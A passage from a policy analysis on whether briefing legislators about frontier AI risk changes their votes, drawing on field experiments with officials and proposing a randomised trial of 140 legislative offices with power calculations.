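The Senate's 2023 AI forums also suggest that senators may be well informed and still not pass a law. Senator Todd Young was "frankly a little surprised" by how little disagreement there was, according to Fortune (2023). But by September 2026, the US still had no federal statute comparable to the EU's AI Act. Senators can easily agree in a forum that AI needs rules, because nobody there has to vote on a particular one.

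### How frontier AI differs from a tax letter

The Brazilian mayors heard about trials in which researchers had counted how many people paid their taxes. No trial can measure the probability that AI will cause human extinction, so briefings on that risk depend partly on forecasts from experts, who disagree. Other claims are easier to check, such as what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face or whether a whistleblower law covers AI developers. In Bergan and colleagues' experiment, local officials responded to strong evidence but hardly to weak evidence. If officials treat AI in the same way, a briefing should separate documented events from forecasts, so that doubts about the forecasts do not discredit the rest.

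The facts about AI also go out of date quickly. Two years after their session, tax officials in Brazil could still use what they had learned, because reminder letters worked much as they had before. Chinnu Parinandi, who studied state legislators' votes on AI up to 2022, told the Niskanen Center that the research was already dated. An official briefed only once could, a year later, be confident in an outdated view of what AI systems can do. Shorter, repeated briefings might help, and so might training in judging evidence, like the course in Pakistan. No experiment described here has tested either for AI.

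Authority over AI is much more divided than authority over the letters a town sends. Suppose an AI bill needs the support of a committee chair, the Senate, the House and the president, and each has an independent 50% chance of supporting it. The bill then has a 6.25% chance of becoming law. If a briefing raises the chair's chance of support to 60%, the bill's chance rises to 7.5%. If a briefing raised the chance of support by the same 10 points for a mayor who can act alone, the chance of adoption would also rise by 10 points.

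These obstacles exist in the United States. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that in late September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" on AI but no legislation. Members of the UK Parliament who are not ministers have even less direct power. One interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez now mentions possible actions earlier in the conversation.

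Industry lobbying on AI adds both information and pressure, whereas tax letters faced no comparable opposition. García Martínez cites plans by technology companies and investors to spend up to $200 million through two political action committees before the 2026 midterms, partly to unseat politicians they considered unsupportive of AI development. A legislator who believed everything in a safety briefing could still vote against the measures it supports, to avoid being targeted.

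The industry does not always agree, however. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Senate talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were sceptical, fearing that the industry would police itself. Officials may therefore hear conflicting advice from equally expert sources, and the effects could cancel out, as those of competing messages did in Druckman's experiment on citizens.

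AI is also becoming a more partisan issue. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, combined a survey of 129 state legislative offices in late 2021 and early 2022 with case studies of state AI laws. They found broad support from both parties in those years, when neither party had yet taken a side and legislators in both trusted nonpartisan experts. Agreement became harder as AI became tied to issues on which the parties already disagreed, as lobbying became more coordinated, and as legislators moved from modest measures to stricter ones.

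The early agreement may have been narrower than it appears, because only about 2% of invited offices took the survey and the case studies covered only bills that had become law. But if the trend is real, motivated reasoning will be a bigger obstacle to briefings now than it was in 2021. The UK may be different, since García Martínez found that a parliamentarian's party affected meetings less than other characteristics, such as a background in computer science.

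### Which findings carry over

The findings on whether information reaches officials probably apply best to AI briefings, because a crowded inbox is an obstacle whatever the subject. A meeting should therefore reach officials more reliably than a mass email, and any email should state its main finding in the message itself.

The evidence on organisational inertia should also apply to AI, at least in agencies. For example, an agency that already collects reports of cyberattacks could add a question to its form about whether an AI agent was involved. This would be a small change to an existing document, like the reworded letters that US cities usually kept. A new office to investigate AI incidents would need staff, a budget and perhaps a law. The added question might achieve much less than the office, but a briefing is more likely to get it adopted.

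The findings on messengers are weaker, since they rest mainly on one staffer and one advocate. Credibility probably matters for frontier AI too, because officials can't easily check most claims about it themselves. A company has a reason to play down risks that would justify strict rules, and a group campaigning for a ban has a reason to emphasise them. So an official could reasonably trust a company more when it admits a danger, and a safety group more when it reports that a model passed a test.

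The size of the effect in Brazil should not carry over to AI bills, because the measure tested there was a cheap letter that raised money and needed only the mayor's approval, and an AI bill may have none of these advantages. The 5-point increase in cosponsorship from Zelizer's briefings may not apply to AI either, because no organised industry opposed the veterans' bills.

### A trial with 140 offices

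An organisation that briefs officials could test its own work at little extra cost. Suppose 140 offices have agreed to a meeting, as many as ControlAI briefed in about 17 months. The organisation can't see them all at once, so a lottery could decide the order without denying anyone a briefing. Half the offices would have their meetings in the first two months, and the other half after month six. Grouping the offices by party, chamber and committee before the draw would make the two halves more alike.

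News, scandals and campaigns by other groups would reach both halves, so they could not systematically favour one. Since every office had agreed to meet, a difference in willingness would not explain the result. The result would apply only to willing offices, but those are the only ones the organisation can brief.

Before the draw, the organisation should publish the outcomes it will measure, with one for each of the four steps.

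| Step | Measure |
| --- | --- |
| Gap | A ten-question quiz on AI before the draw |
| Reception | Whether the meeting took place, and whether the official or only an aide attended |
| Belief revision | A second quiz in month five |
| Decision | Whether the official had cosponsored a named bill by the end of month six |

The main outcome would be whether each office signed a bill. A bill on reporting AI incidents would be suitable if it was open for signatures throughout the trial. In month five, after the second quiz, the organisation would send all 140 offices the same request to support the bill, so the request could not explain a difference between the groups. Someone who does not know which offices were briefed should check the signatures.

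If half of the offices would sign without a briefing, the formula used earlier for a chamber of 100 gives a smallest reliably detectable effect of

2.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 70 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 70) = 0.24, or 24 percentage points.

If only 10% would sign without a briefing, the trial could reliably detect an increase to at least about 28%. If every office answered the quiz, it could detect a difference in scores as small as about 0.47 standard deviations. The trial would therefore be much better at showing whether officials had learned something than whether a modest number had changed their decision.

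Missed meetings would weaken the test. Suppose 90% of the early group had a briefing, and 10% of the waiting group heard much the same from another organisation. The difference in uptake would be 80 percentage points, so the briefing would have to raise support among those it reached by about 30 points to produce a 24-point difference overall.

Spillover is a greater concern, because ControlAI's supporters recruited their colleagues. During the trial, the organisation should not ask briefed officials to introduce it to waiting offices. After the signatures are counted, it should ask every waiting office whether anyone there had seen the briefing material or discussed AI with a briefed colleague. The answers would show how common contact was, but not how much it affected decisions.

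To estimate the effect of that contact, the organisation could divide the offices into 14 groups of ten, putting offices that are likely to talk to each other in the same group. It would brief eight offices early in each of seven groups, and two early in each of the others. That leaves 14 waiting offices in groups where most offices have been briefed, and 56 in groups where most are still waiting. If half of the offices would sign anyway, comparing these two sets of waiting offices could reliably detect a spillover effect only if it were about 42 percentage points or larger, and similarity within groups would raise that threshold. The organisation could therefore use one trial of this size to count contacts, but probably not to measure their effect.

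Waiting could also change what officials do. An office with a briefing scheduled might put off signing until it took place, which would make the early briefings look more effective than they were. The organisation could reduce this problem by agreeing to meet but setting the date only shortly beforehand.

A different lottery could detect smaller effects. Following Zelizer's design, the organisation could brief each office on two AI bills drawn at random from a list of eight. With 140 offices, there would be 280 office-bill pairs with a briefing and 840 without. If offices sign 10% of bills without a briefing and their decisions are independent, the trial could detect an increase to about 17%. But it would test whether details about one bill raise support for that bill, not whether a general briefing on the dangers of AI changes decisions. AI bills also overlap, so explaining one could easily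 affect an official's view of the others.

A trial of a general briefing would need about 784 offices to detect a 10-point effect if half of the offices would sign anyway. That would take roughly eight years of meetings at ControlAI's pace. Several organisations could finish sooner by using the same lottery, quiz and main outcome in different state legislatures. Votes could be an additional outcome where bills reach the floor. Researchers could start from the method of Parinandi and colleagues, who identified 181 state AI bills and matched them to individual legislators' roll-call votes.
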